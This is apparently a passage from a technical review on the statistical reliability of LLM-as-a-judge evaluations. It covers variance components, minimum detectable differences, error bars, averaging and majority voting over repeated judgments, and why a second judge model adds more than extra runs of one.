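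- System-by-item variance, $\sigma_{si}^2$, arises because some systems do relatively better on some items.
- System-by-judge variance, $\sigma_{sj}^2$, arises because judges disagree about which systems are better.
- Three-way variance, $\sigma_{sij}^2$, covers disagreements between judges about a system's answers to particular items.
- Residual variance, $\sigma_e^2$, is the run-to-run variation of a judge.

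Results from Zhu and colleagues show how system-by-judge variance can affect a ranking. On MT-Bench's scale from 1 to 10, GPT-5.2 scored itself 0.76 points above Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Llama 3.3 70B put Claude ahead by 0.25 points. The other three judges put the two models within 0.1 points of each other.

The next table applies Anand's formula to MT-Bench with one judge. The values marked ≈ are back-calculated from the published reliability and MDD figures.

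| Source | Variance | 30 items, 1 run | 80 items, 1 run | 30 items, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System-by-item | 0.286 | 0.0095 | 0.0036 | 0.0095 |
| System-by-judge | ≈0.029 | 0.0290 | 0.0290 | 0.0290 |
| Three-way | 0.267 | 0.0089 | 0.0033 | 0.0089 |
| Residual | ≈0.12 | 0.0040 | 0.0015 | 0.0004 |
| **Error variance** | | **0.0514** | **0.0374** | **0.0478** |
| **MDD (0–5 scale)** | | **0.63** | **0.54** | **0.61** |

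Using ten runs instead of one reduces the minimum detectable difference (MDD) by only 0.02 points, because run-to-run variation is a small part of the error. Using all 80 questions reduces it more, but only adding judges can reduce the system-by-judge term. With 80 questions, the MDD is 0.54, but it would be 0.77 for 80% power.

| Item set | MDD with 30 items | MDD at full size |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.63 | 0.54 (80 items) |
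| Arena-Hard | 0.71 | 0.61 (500 items) |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.58 | 0.41 (805 items) |
| Anand's selected items | 1.24 | 1.24 (30 items) |

The minimum detectable difference (MDD) has to be judged against the spread of the systems' scores, so a larger MDD does not always mean a worse benchmark. The systems' average scores spanned 2.63 points on Anand's own items but only 1.09 points on MT-Bench. With 30 MT-Bench items, two systems would have to differ by more than half the gap between the best and worst of the 42 for the difference to be detectable. The Arena-Hard figures are the least certain because they come from only 17 items.

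Anand used one general rubric for all the items. Scoring the same material with MT-Bench's prompt, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers lowered the MDD with 30 items slightly, from 0.61 to 0.56 on the common 0-to-5 scale. The judges included a deliberately weak model and an older one, so a panel of current judges would probably disagree less and have a lower MDD.

### Crowded rankings

The risk of ranking two models in the wrong order falls gradually as the gap between them grows, with no sudden drop at the MDD. The table below uses the error variance for MT-Bench with 80 items, one judge and one run. A gap of 0.2 points on MT-Bench's own scale is 0.11 points on the 0-to-5 scale.

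| True gap (0–5 scale) | Chance of the wrong order | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49% | 5% |
| 0.11 | 34% | 7% |
| 0.28 | 15% | 18% |
| 0.54 | 2% | 51% |
| 0.77 | 0.2% | 80% |
| 1.00 | under 0.1% | 96% |

If the true difference between the two models scoring 7.4 and 7.2 is 0.2 points, repeating the evaluation with new questions and another judge would reverse their order about one time in three. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the higher-scoring model is better.

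Anand estimates that one judge would put neighbouring systems in the true top ten in the wrong order 45 to 49% of the time, and that using three judges would hardly reduce this rate. These errors matter less than the rate suggests, because the neighbours differed by only 0.010 to 0.013 points on average, which few users would notice. But giving them separate ranks on a leaderboard implies more precision than the leaderboard has.

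Dalerci and colleagues found similar crowding among 39 models in their German public-sector benchmark. They calculated a 95% interval for each model and checked whether the intervals of neighbouring models in the ranking overlapped. The intervals did not overlap for 18.4% of neighbouring pairs in summarisation, 5.3% in question answering and 2.6% in topic extraction. In question answering, the leader's interval overlapped with those of 15 other models. Dalerci and colleagues therefore recommend reading those results as broad tiers.

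Requiring two models' 95% confidence intervals not to overlap is stricter than testing the difference between their scores. Intervals of equal width are separate only if the scores differ by more than 3.92 standard errors of a single score, while an unpaired test at the 5% level requires a difference of 2.77. A paired test on the same items could require even less, so the benchmark can probably distinguish more of its models than this analysis indicates.

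The gap between models' scores also depends on the benchmark. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit for running several multi-turn benchmarks, reports overlapping intervals on MT-Bench-101 for GPT-5.4 (92.6 to 93.9%) and Gemma-4-31B (92.0 to 93.3%). On SafeDialBench, the intervals are far apart, at 64.7 to 69.3% for GPT-5.4 and 49.4 to 53.9% for Gemma-4-31B.

### Published improvements

Anand also collected improvements that papers reported on judged benchmarks. Of the 157 usable comparisons, 60 had pointwise scores that Anand could convert to the 0-to-5 scale. Their median improvement was 0.28 points, which is below the MDD of every item set in the study.

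Most of the 60 improvements came from benchmarks whose noise nobody had measured, so the fairest comparison is with the 17 on MT-Bench. Their median was 0.17 points, and all were below MT-Bench's MDD of 0.54. If an improvement of 0.17 points is real, an evaluation with 80 questions and one judge has about a 10% chance of producing a significant result. The measured gap would have to be at least 0.54 points, more than three times the true one, to be significant. A significant result from an evaluation with such low power is therefore likely to exaggerate the improvement.

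The comparison does not show that the 17 improvements are false. It also uses a demanding standard, because Anand's MDD applies to claims that should hold with other judges. If the claim is only that a method scores higher with one particular judge, the system-by-judge term drops out and the MDD for 80 questions falls to about 0.25 points. At least nine of the 17 improvements were no larger than 0.17 points, so they would still be too small.

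The MDD may also be too high for papers that compare a model with a slightly modified version of itself. Anand's variances are averages over 42 quite different systems. Wang found that two model versions trained from the same starting point succeeded and failed on much the same programming tasks, so almost all of the noise in their comparison came from random variation in individual answers. The system-by-item variance for closely related models could therefore be well below 0.286.

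Papers often don't disclose enough for readers to check how noise affected a comparison. Anand drew a sample from 628 papers and had a language model record what each one disclosed about its evaluation. Only 19.8% of the papers with a judged comparison stated whether they had repeated the evaluation, and 45.8% reported any measure of uncertainty. A human who coded 30 of the papers without seeing the model's answers got a similar figure for repetition, 16.7%. The repetition figures may be too high, because they count papers that called the judge twice only to swap the order of two answers. Anand gives the sample behind the rates as 227 papers in one place and 92 in another.

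### What error bars leave out

Careful papers now usually estimate their uncertainty with a resampling method called the bootstrap. The software draws a new set of scenarios at random from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the gap between the models' scores. After thousands of draws, the spread of the results gives an error bar. The error bar shows how much the gap depends on the choice of scenarios, but not how much it depends on the choice of judge, because every draw uses scores from the same judge.

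Anand found that resampling items alone, the usual method, gave error bars of 0.34 to 0.49 points on either side of the gap, compared with MDDs of 0.58 to 1.24. The usual error bars were too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8. For MT-Bench with 30 items, the variances in the table give error bars of 0.42 points without the system-by-judge term and 0.63 with it. With 80 items, they give 0.25 and 0.54, so adding items narrows the error bar that omits this term but also makes it reflect a smaller share of the uncertainty.

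Messing (2026) reached a similar conclusion from other data in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. In evaluations of safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than those that also accounted for the choice of judge and prompt. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items grew. The 53 to 70% range does not apply directly to comparisons between models, because 43.8% of the variance in the safety data came from judges being generally strict or lenient, and that part cancels when the same judge scores both models.

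Anand found few false alarms in a direct test, although narrow error bars might be expected to produce many. For twelve systems, Anand generated two extra sets of answers with identical settings, so the true gap between the sets was zero. Under the most common published protocol, only 2.5% of these pairs showed a significant gap, below the nominal 5%. This suggests that the main problem is low power, which makes real improvements hard to tell from noise.

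However, the test used Anand's own items rather than MT-Bench, and it compared two copies of the same system, which give a judge no difference in style to prefer. Two different systems can be equally good on average across judges while one judge consistently favours one of them. With the MT-Bench variances and an error bar based on items alone, the gap between two such systems would appear significant about 20% of the time with 30 items and 35% with 80. Such a result is a false positive only if the claim is meant to hold for other judges too.

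Resampling also has to account for how the data are grouped. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) tests models on the same conversations in ten languages. The ten translations of a conversation are not independent, so the resampling keeps or drops them together. The paper also notes that its intervals do not reflect the randomness in the models' replies.

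*Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five models to handle instructions that arrive over several turns and tested them on 103 instructions, with ten simulated conversations for each. It accounts for randomness in both the instructions and the conversations by resampling instructions, then conversations within each instruction. It uses the same instructions to compare the models before and after training. For all five models, the lower end of the interval for the improvement was at least 13.5 percentage points. Improvements of that size are convincing even if the intervals are somewhat too narrow.

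### Do the numbers apply to longer conversations?

Every MT-Bench question has two turns, but Anand never mentions the second. The only MT-Bench prompt template Anand names is the one for judging a first answer, and the benchmark's software has a separate template for second turns. The MDD of 0.63 therefore most likely describes single answers, as do the figures for the other item sets.

The formula works for conversations of any length, but the variances would have to be measured again. Each system in Anand's study normally answered each item once, so the system-by-item variance of 0.286 includes random variation in single answers. In a long conversation, this variation comes from every turn and from the simulated user's behaviour. In EVA-Bench, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live's score for moving the call forward had a standard error of 0.024, so an unpaired comparison with an equally variable agent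 would have an MDD of about 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale, or 0.33 on a 0-to-5 scale. These figures include variation across scenarios, across conversations and from run to run, but not disagreements between judges.

Those disagreements may be larger in longer conversations. In MindEval's ten-turn mental health sessions, Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.45 points higher than GPT-5.2 when Claude was the judge, but 0.18 points lower when Qwen 2.5 7B was. The published averages for all five models and judges imply a system-by-judge variance of about 0.18 on MindEval's 1-to-5 scale. With a single judge, that variance alone would make the MDD about 1.2 points. This estimate is rough because it comes from only five judges, including a small older model, and each judge also scored its own conversations.

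MindEval's ranking was more stable than MT-Bench's. When Zhu and colleagues repeatedly picked one judge at random, its top model differed from the full panel's in 51% of trials on MT-Bench but only 20% on MindEval. This is probably because the models' scores were farther apart on MindEval. Their panel averages ranged from 2.48 to 4.43, with a clear leader, while the top three models on MT-Bench were within 0.14 points of each other.

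### Why noisy judges can still separate clearly different models

A judge can be unreliable on single conversations and still identify the better of two models, provided that its errors are mostly random. If the score differences on individual scenarios have a standard deviation of $s$ and the true gap is $d$, the number of scenarios needed for 80% power is

$$n = \left(\frac{2.80\,s}{d}\right)^2$$

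With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a gap of 1 point between models takes about 18 scenarios, a gap of 0.5 takes 71, and a gap of 0.1 takes almost 1,800. Halving the gap quadruples the number of scenarios needed, so a judge that is adequate for large differences can be too noisy to detect small ones.

Mishler, in *Even (very) noisy LLM evaluators are useful for improving AI agents*, compared evaluator scores with true results on five tasks, using 25 versions of an agent per task and 50 recorded attempts per version. A language model designed the evaluators, and software determined the true result of each attempt. In the word-guessing game Wordle, the correlation between the evaluator's scores and the true results was only 0.41 for single attempts but 0.96 for the versions' averages, and the evaluator picked the better of two versions 87% of the time. Averaging helped less on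 a business management task, where the correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.50 and the evaluator picked the better version in only about 64% of pairs.

High correlations like the one for Wordle are easier to reach when the systems differ widely. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) makes this point about search systems, where adding weak systems to a test can raise the correlation even if the judge cannot tell the best ones apart.

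More data also cannot correct a judge that consistently favours the worse model. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five recent judges compare pairs of single answers from Chatbot Arena that already had human votes. The judges agreed only weakly with the votes on individual pairs, with a median kappa of 0.22. Han and Kim then took 23 pairs of systems for which people had a clear preference and measured how many verdicts each judge needed to match that preference in at least 95% of random samples.

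| Source of verdicts | Pairs needing 25 verdicts | Pairs needing 50 or 100 | Pairs not reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 | 4 | 16 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts for 22 of the 23 pairs, often fewer than people needed. GPT-6 Luna failed to match the human preference on 16 pairs at any sample size up to 100. It reached statistically significant conclusions on 14 pairs, but seven of them contradicted the human preference. Some of these disagreements may reflect the human voters' tastes rather than the judge's mistakes. But if a judge does favour the worse model, adding more conversations will only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

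## Averaging repeated judgments

Judging the same transcript several times and combining the results reduces the judge's random error. This requires no new conversations, so it is often the cheapest fix. The number of repeats worth running ranges from one to several dozen, depending on how the scores will be used.

### How quickly the noise falls

Averaging $k$ judge samples divides the noise in the score by $\sqrt{k}$, according to the standard-error formula. Yagubyan measured 0.60 points of noise in single scores, so averaging four samples leaves 0.30 points, nine leaves 0.20 and 36 leaves 0.10. The first few repeats reduce the noise most, but they may not be enough for a close comparison. If two answers truly differ by 0.2 points, scoring each once puts them in the wrong order about 41% of the time. Averaging nine scores per answer lowers that to 24%, and averaging about 50 lowers it to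 5%.

Averaging divides the noise variance by $k$ and leaves the real differences between conversations alone. If one score has a reliability of $\rho$, the mean of $k$ scores therefore has a reliability of

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

The Spearman-Brown formula, which comes from research on how a test's length affects its reliability, estimates the reliability of the mean of several scores. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a single score from GPT-4o-mini had a reliability of 0.575. The formula gives 0.80 for the mean of three such scores and 0.93 for the mean of ten. GPT-4.1-mini started at 0.774 and would reach 0.91 with three. To reach 0.90, an evaluator would need seven scores from GPT-4o-mini but only three from GPT-4.1-mini. These counts apply only to sets of answers that vary in quality about as much as those in the experiment.

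Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, measured how a judge's mean score converges with repeated scoring. Four open judges, including GPT-OSS-120B, scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems 64 times each on a scale from 1 to 10. Son and colleagues then drew smaller sets of scores and compared their means with the mean of all 64. With eight or more scores, the means differed by less than half a point on average. This is a loose bound, since eight scores would meet it even if single scores had a standard deviation of almost 1.8 points. It also describes closeness to the judge's own average, which may be wrong. Even with all 64 scores, GPT-OSS-120B gave its highest average to a correct solution on only 67% of the problems.

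### Averaging breaks ties

A judge that scores in whole numbers often gives two answers the same score even when it slightly prefers one of them. If each answer is scored several times, the averages are rarely equal, so they can show which answer the judge prefers.

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested averaging on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has one correct answer and three worse ones. GPT-5.4 wrote a short explanation and a score from 1 to 10 for each answer, at a temperature of 1, and the highest-scoring answer counted as its choice. It chose the correct answer 71.7% of the time with one score per answer and 81.5% of the time with the mean of eight. The much smaller GPT-5.4 nano gained more, rising from 52.3% to 71.4%. Averaging three scores gave roughly 70% of the improvement from averaging eight. That is close to what the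 variance formula predicts, because averaging three scores removes two-thirds of the noise variance and averaging eight removes seven-eighths.

Much of the gain depends on the scoring rule, however. Lail and Markham counted every tie as an error, and averaging reduced ties from 20.4% of the examples to 4.5%. The share of outright wrong choices rose from 7.9% to 14.0% because some former ties went to a wrong answer. If each tie had earned half a point, the expected score from a coin toss between two answers, accuracy would have risen only from about 81.9% to 83.8%. Averaging therefore looks far more valuable when an evaluation has to name a winner than when it can accept a tie.

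The eight samples cost only about five times as much as one because the service charged for the prompt once and for each reply separately. The savings should be larger for long conversations, since the transcript makes up most of the prompt. At the same prices, with a prompt ten times as long and replies of the same length, eight samples would cost only about 1.8 times as much as one. Not every service offers this discount, and Anand paid the full price for every repeat. The examples in RewardBench 2 average only about 576 tokens, so it is unclear how well the accuracy gains carry over to long transcripts.

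### Mean, median or majority vote

Suppose a judge scores one transcript five times and returns 7, 7, 8, 7 and 3. The mean is 6.4, while the median and the most common score are both 7. The best summary depends on where the 3 came from. If the scoring software misread a badly formatted output, as sometimes happened in Lau's experiment, the median is better than the mean because the stray value doesn't change it. But the 3 may reflect a real lapse in the middle of the conversation that the other four scores don't reflect. In that case the mean keeps some information that the median discards.

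The median is less precise than the mean when there are no stray values. For normally distributed errors, it needs about 57% more samples to reach the same precision. On a coarse scale it moves in jumps, so the scores 7, 7, 7, 8 and 8 have the same median as five 7s.

For yes-or-no verdicts, the median is the same as the majority vote. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn legal consultations, uses the median to combine three different judges. Its scores come from separate rulings on whether the assistant met each requirement. If the three rulings are 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1, whereas the mean is 0.67, a value that no judge gave. For the same reason, the median suits three runs of one judge when somebody has to act on the verdict.

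A majority vote is less suitable for computing a benchmark's pass rate, because it changes the quantity being estimated. Suppose a judge would pass each of 100 transcripts in 60% of its runs. The average of all its verdicts stays near 60% regardless of the number of runs. If each transcript instead gets the majority verdict of five runs, the expected pass rate is 68%, and with eleven runs it is 75%. Pass rates based on majority votes of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable, even with the same judge and transcripts.

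*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared several rules for combining scores from reworded versions of a prompt, which vary for more reasons than scores from identical repeats do. On all three datasets, the average score correlated more strongly with human scores than the most common score did. On TopicalChat, the correlation was 0.55 for the average and 0.44 for the most common score. A stricter rule, which required more than half of the scores to agree, reached 0.62, but it left out the items on which the scores were most divided. Filling in those items with their averages lowered the correlation to 0.51, below plain averaging. On one of the other datasets, the filled-in version still did better than plain averaging, so the evidence for the stricter rule is mixed.

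### The arithmetic of a majority vote

If a judge gives its usual verdict with probability $p$ on each call, and the calls are independent, the chance that a majority of $k$ calls gives that verdict is

$$P_k = \sum_{i > k/2} \binom{k}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{k-i}$$

for an odd number of calls. The table shows how much this depends on $p$.

| Usual verdict in a single call | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
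|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| 55% | 57% | 59% | 63% |

Majority voting works quickly when the judge is already fairly consistent and slowly when it is nearly split. If a judge gives one verdict 55% of the time, it would take about 270 votes for the majority to have a 95% chance of matching that verdict. Few evaluations could collect that many, and the winner would hardly be worth knowing. Reporting the 55–45 split is more informative, because it already contains almost all the information the judge can provide about the case.

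If a coin toss breaks ties, two votes are no more accurate than one, and four are no more accurate than three, so odd numbers make better use of the money. The evaluator can also stop as soon as one verdict has a majority of the planned votes, such as three out of five. This always gives the same result as the full vote, and if each call is correct 80% of the time, a vote of five takes 3.6 calls on average.

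A few matching verdicts do not prove that a case is clear. A judge that is split 55 to 45 between two verdicts returns the same verdict three times in a row about 26% of the time, and five times in a row about 7% of the time.

### Yagubyan's reliability curve

Real sets of items include both clear cases and near-ties. To see how voting affects such a mixture, Yagubyan drew smaller random sets from the 50 pairwise verdicts on each of the 29 questions and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50.

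| Trials in the vote | Match with the 50-trial majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86.6% |
| 3 | about 90% |
| 11 | about 95% |
| 20 | about 97% |

The figure for a single trial nearly restates the mean flip rate, but the curve also shows how slowly the remaining disagreement disappears. On the 14 stable questions, one trial was enough for a 90% match and three for 95%. On the 15 unstable ones, a 90% match took 15 trials, and even 50 did not reach 95%. The paper's abstract gives 15 trials as the number for a 95% match, but the detailed results give it for 90%.

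The unstable questions had an average flip rate of 23.6%. If they all had exactly that rate and two possible verdicts, nine votes would give a match rate of about 96%. The actual curve is much flatter because some questions were split almost evenly, and more votes help very little on those. An average flip rate is therefore a poor guide to how many repeats an evaluation needs.

For the closest questions, the reference is itself uncertain. If a judge favours one answer in 55% of its runs, the majority of 50 runs will favour the other answer about one time in four.

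The curve also measures agreement with the judge's own majority, not accuracy. Yagubyan calls verdicts outside the majority "incorrect outcomes", but the experiment had no correct answers to compare them with. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini had different 50-trial majorities on seven of the 29 questions, so at least one majority must have been wrong on each of those questions. More repeats would not have helped, because they cannot remove an error that all of a judge's samples share.

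### When voting improves accuracy

Haldar and Hockenmaier did have human labels to compare with. In their summary task, from the SummaC benchmark, each judge decided three times whether a summary was consistent with its source article. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on consistent summaries and accuracy on inconsistent ones.

| Judge | Single run, on average | Majority of three | Sampling switched off |
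|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The majority vote improved all three judges by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. For DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, it did better than the best of the three single runs.

Such a gain is not guaranteed. If a judge is right about an item with probability $p$ on each call, a vote of three changes its chance of being right by

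$$P_3 - p = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

Voting raises accuracy on items that the judge gets right more than 50% of the time and lowers it on items that the judge gets right less often than that. For example, 70% accuracy on an item rises to 78%, while 30% falls to 22%. The vote therefore helps overall only if the judge's unstable verdicts lean towards the right answer more often than away from it. That was evidently true of the summaries, but an evaluator cannot confirm it for a new task without knowing the correct answers for some items.

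Switching off sampling lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 3.0 points compared with a vote over repeated runs. It also lowered accuracy compared with a single sampled run, but by an amount that could be due to chance. One likely reason is that a judge without sampling picks the most probable token at every step and so follows a single line of reasoning, which may not lead to the verdict it would reach most often with sampling.

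Lail and Markham found a similar pattern with GPT-5.4. A single score was about equally accurate at temperatures of 0 and 1, but the mean of eight scores was 77.1% accurate at 0 and 81.5% accurate at 1. At 0 the eight scores are often identical, so averaging them has less effect and breaks fewer ties. An evaluator who plans to average should therefore leave some randomness in the judge's scores.

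Disagreement among repeated scores only weakly predicts a judging error. In Lail and Markham's data, a wrongly judged example had more variable scores than a correctly judged one in about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. They also tried using this variability to decide which answers to send to a more expensive model, but averaging eight scores from a cheap model was more cost-effective.

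### Reading the distribution from token probabilities

Repeated sampling is one way to find out how a judge's scores are distributed. Another is to look at the probabilities that the model computes just before it writes the score, which some services return along with the text. If $p(s)$ is the probability of score $s$, the expected score is

$$E[s] = \sum_s s\, p(s)$$

If a judge assigns a 60% probability to a 7 and 40% to an 8, weighting each score by its probability gives 7.4 from a single call. The mean of many samples would approach the same value.

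Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) used this weighting in *G-EVAL*, an early GPT-4 judge, and estimated the probabilities by sampling 20 times at a temperature of 1. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) later used the same procedure to grade personalised writing. Weighting each score by how often it appears in the 20 samples gives the ordinary mean of those samples.

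In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared a judge's expected score with its most likely score, which is the one it returns at a temperature of 0. They tested GPT-4o and three small open judges on pairs of answers from MT-Bench and RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. The next table shows the accuracy of two judges that scored each RewardBench answer from 1 to 9 without first writing an explanation. A tie counted as half right.

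| Score taken from the distribution | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely score | 84.0% | 72.2% |
| Median | 84.6% | 73.6% |
| Mean, rounded to a whole number | 85.2% | 75.0% |
| Mean | 88.0% | 79.3% |

Ties account for nearly all of the accuracy gained by using the mean score instead of the most likely score. When two answers have the same most likely score, the mean can still capture a slight difference between them. GPT-4o's most likely scores were tied on 17% of the pairs, and the mean picked the right answer in 72% of those. Since ties receive half credit, raising accuracy on these pairs from 50% to 72% adds 3.7 percentage points overall, compared with an actual gain of 4.0. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation accounts for 6.7 of the 7.1 points gained.

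A finer scale helps if an evaluation needs whole-number scores. When Wang and colleagues switched to a scale from 1 to 99, the rounded mean from GPT-4o tied on only 3% of pairs and was almost as accurate as the exact mean. The finer scale did not help the most likely score, which still tied on 20% of pairs.

### How a written explanation narrows the distribution

Most judges write an explanation before the score. The token probabilities for the score then depend on that explanation, which already favors a particular judgment. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o's score distributions on RewardBench had an average standard deviation of about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale without an explanation and 0.3 points with one.

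*G-VEval* (2024), which uses GPT-4o to grade image and video captions, sets out the reason. The overall probability of a score is an average over all the explanations $R_j$ that the judge might write:

$$p(s) = \sum_j p(s \mid R_j)\, p(R_j)$$

Suppose a judge writes a favourable explanation 40% of the time and a critical one 60% of the time. After a favourable explanation, it gives an 8 with 95% probability and a 7 otherwise. After a critical one, these probabilities are reversed. The judge looks nearly certain after either explanation, with a standard deviation of 0.22 points, but the standard deviation across both is 0.49 points. The token probabilities from one call therefore capture only about a fifth of the total variance, and the rest comes from which explanation the judge writes.

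*G-VEval* reports that different explanations led to almost the same expected score in its experiments, so one call was enough. That may not hold for a long conversation, where one explanation might focus mainly on an early mistake and another on a good recovery. Sampling several explanations and averaging their expected scores is safer. In the example, this would need only about a fifth fewer samples than averaging the written scores, so an evaluator without token probabilities loses little by averaging the written scores instead.

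Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations often make judges less accurate. With the expected score, leaving out the explanation raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench from 72.7% to 79.3%, but GPT-4o's only from 87.4% to 88.0%. But the small judges usually did better with an explanation when they named the better of two answers without scoring them. Each judge wrote only one explanation, with sampling switched off, so the results do not show that explanations reduce accuracy when the evaluator averages over several of them, as Lail and Markham did.

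### Ten to fifty repeats, or one?

Yagubyan recommends at least 10 judge samples per item, 20 for published results and 50 for decisions such as a model release. Anand found that running each judge once per item was best at every budget examined. These recommendations don't conflict, because Yagubyan's curve concerns the verdict on an individual item, while Anand's calculation concerns an average over many items.

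Anand's result follows from the error formula for comparisons between models, which divides the run-to-run variance by the total number of judge calls per system. For a fixed number of calls, this part of the error is the same whether the evaluator uses them for more items, judges or repeats. Adding items or judges also reduces other parts of the error, which repeats do not affect. A single run is therefore optimal whatever the variances are, if every call costs the same and new items are available at no extra cost.

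The MT-Bench variances from Anand's study show how large the effect is with 120 calls per system.

| Use of 120 judge calls | Error variance | Minimum detectable difference (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 items, 4 judges, 1 run | 0.020 | 0.39 |
| 10 items, 4 judges, 3 runs | 0.044 | 0.58 |
| 30 items, 1 judge, 4 runs | 0.048 | 0.61 |

The best design for 360 calls was 60 items with six judges, and for 1,080 calls it was 108 items with ten judges. The second design was not possible, because MT-Bench has only 80 questions and Anand had nine judges. An evaluator who has used every available item and judge can only add repeats. Repeats are also more useful when they cost less than other calls, as in Lail and Markham's experiment, or when every new item requires a new conversation. The allocation formula for conversations and judgments accounts for these costs, and it gave one to three judge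 samples per conversation in the examples based on real evaluations.

When a company has to decide whether a particular chat broke its rules, the judge's errors can't cancel across other chats. With a standard deviation of 0.60 points, averaging ten samples reduces the noise in that chat's score to 0.19 points, which may well change the decision. In an average over 500 chats, a single sample of each already leaves only 0.027 points of judge noise. Ten samples of each would lower this to 0.008 points but require 4,500 extra calls, and differences between the chats would usually add far more uncertainty to the average than the judge does.

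Yagubyan's advice is therefore sound for individual verdicts but hard to justify for leaderboards, which rank models by their averages. The lower two recommendations also specify a temperature of 0, although the reliability curve behind them comes from trials at a temperature of 1. At 0, verdicts flipped so rarely that one trial matched the judge's own majority about as often as a vote of eleven did at 1.

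One run per item is not enough to measure run-to-run variation, but only a subset of the items needs repeating. With a benchmark of 500 conversations, an evaluator could judge a random 50 three times each, which adds 100 calls and gives a usable estimate of the judge's noise. The evaluator can then reserve votes over more runs for conversations where the individual verdict matters and the first few runs disagree.

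## Why repeating one judge does not replace a second judge

Suppose one judge rewards an assistant for asking follow-up questions, while another penalizes the same questions as stalling. If one of two target models asks many of them, the first judge will score that model higher in nearly every run. More runs or conversations will make this preference look more certain, but they won't show that the second judge scores the other model higher.

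### The single-judge ceiling

In Anand's formula for the error in a system's score, more test items reduce every term except the system-by-judge variance, $\sigma_{sj}^2$. The reliability of the scores depends on how this error compares with $\sigma_s^2$, the variance of the systems' true average scores:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_\delta^2}$$

With one judge and an ever larger number of items, all that remains of the error variance $\sigma_\delta^2$ is $\sigma_{sj}^2$. Reliability therefore approaches a ceiling:

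$$\lim_{n_i \to \infty} E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

On MT-Bench, $\sigma_s^2$ is 0.044 and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ is about 0.029, so adding questions cannot raise reliability above 0.60, which is below the common threshold of 0.8. Reliability is 0.46 with 30 questions and 0.54 with all 80.

The ceiling depends heavily on which judges are included. Six of Anand's nine judges were current models, three from each of two companies. The other three were a deliberately weak model, an older model and a second copy of one of the six, served by a different provider.

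| Item set | Ceiling with all nine judges | Ceiling with the six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 |
| Anand's selected items | 0.746 | 0.929 |

Anand treats the results from the six current judges as the main ones, since few people would choose the other three. With those six, only MT-Bench stays below 0.8, with a 95% interval of 0.68 to 0.87.

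The second copy's disagreement with the original was only 1.4 to 5.0% as large as the disagreement between different current models. Using the same model from two providers therefore adds almost no independent evidence and does not count as adding a second judge.

A different model adds much more. The next table continues the MT-Bench example, using the variances from all nine judges.

| Design | Judge calls per system | Minimum detectable difference (0–5 scale) |
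|---|---|---|
| 30 items, 1 judge, 1 run | 30 | 0.63 |
| 30 items, 1 judge, 10 runs | 300 | 0.61 |
| 80 items, 1 judge, 1 run | 80 | 0.54 |
| Unlimited items, 1 judge | – | 0.47 |
| 30 items, 2 judges, 1 run | 60 | 0.48 |
| 80 items, 2 judges, 1 run | 160 | 0.40 |

Scores from two judges on 30 questions are nearly as reliable as scores from one judge on an unlimited number of questions. The number of questions still matters, however. Anand calculates that reaching a reliability of 0.8 on MT-Bench with 30 questions would take 25 judges, because the system-by-item term alone accounts for 0.0095 of the 0.0110 error variance that a reliability of 0.8 allows. With all 80 questions, the same variances imply that five judges would be enough.

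### A better rubric raises the ceiling

Replacing Anand's general rubric with MT-Bench's own prompt, scale and reference answers raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 for the same 38 systems, 33 questions and eight judges. The number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 questions fell from 18 to 3. (The six current judges also reach 0.798 with the general rubric, but that is a coincidence.)

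The minimum detectable difference fell only slightly, so most of the gain came from the systems' scores spreading further apart. Differences between systems made up 8.4% of the variance in scores, up from 4.8%. Because the prompt, the scale and the reference answers changed together, the experiment cannot show which helped.

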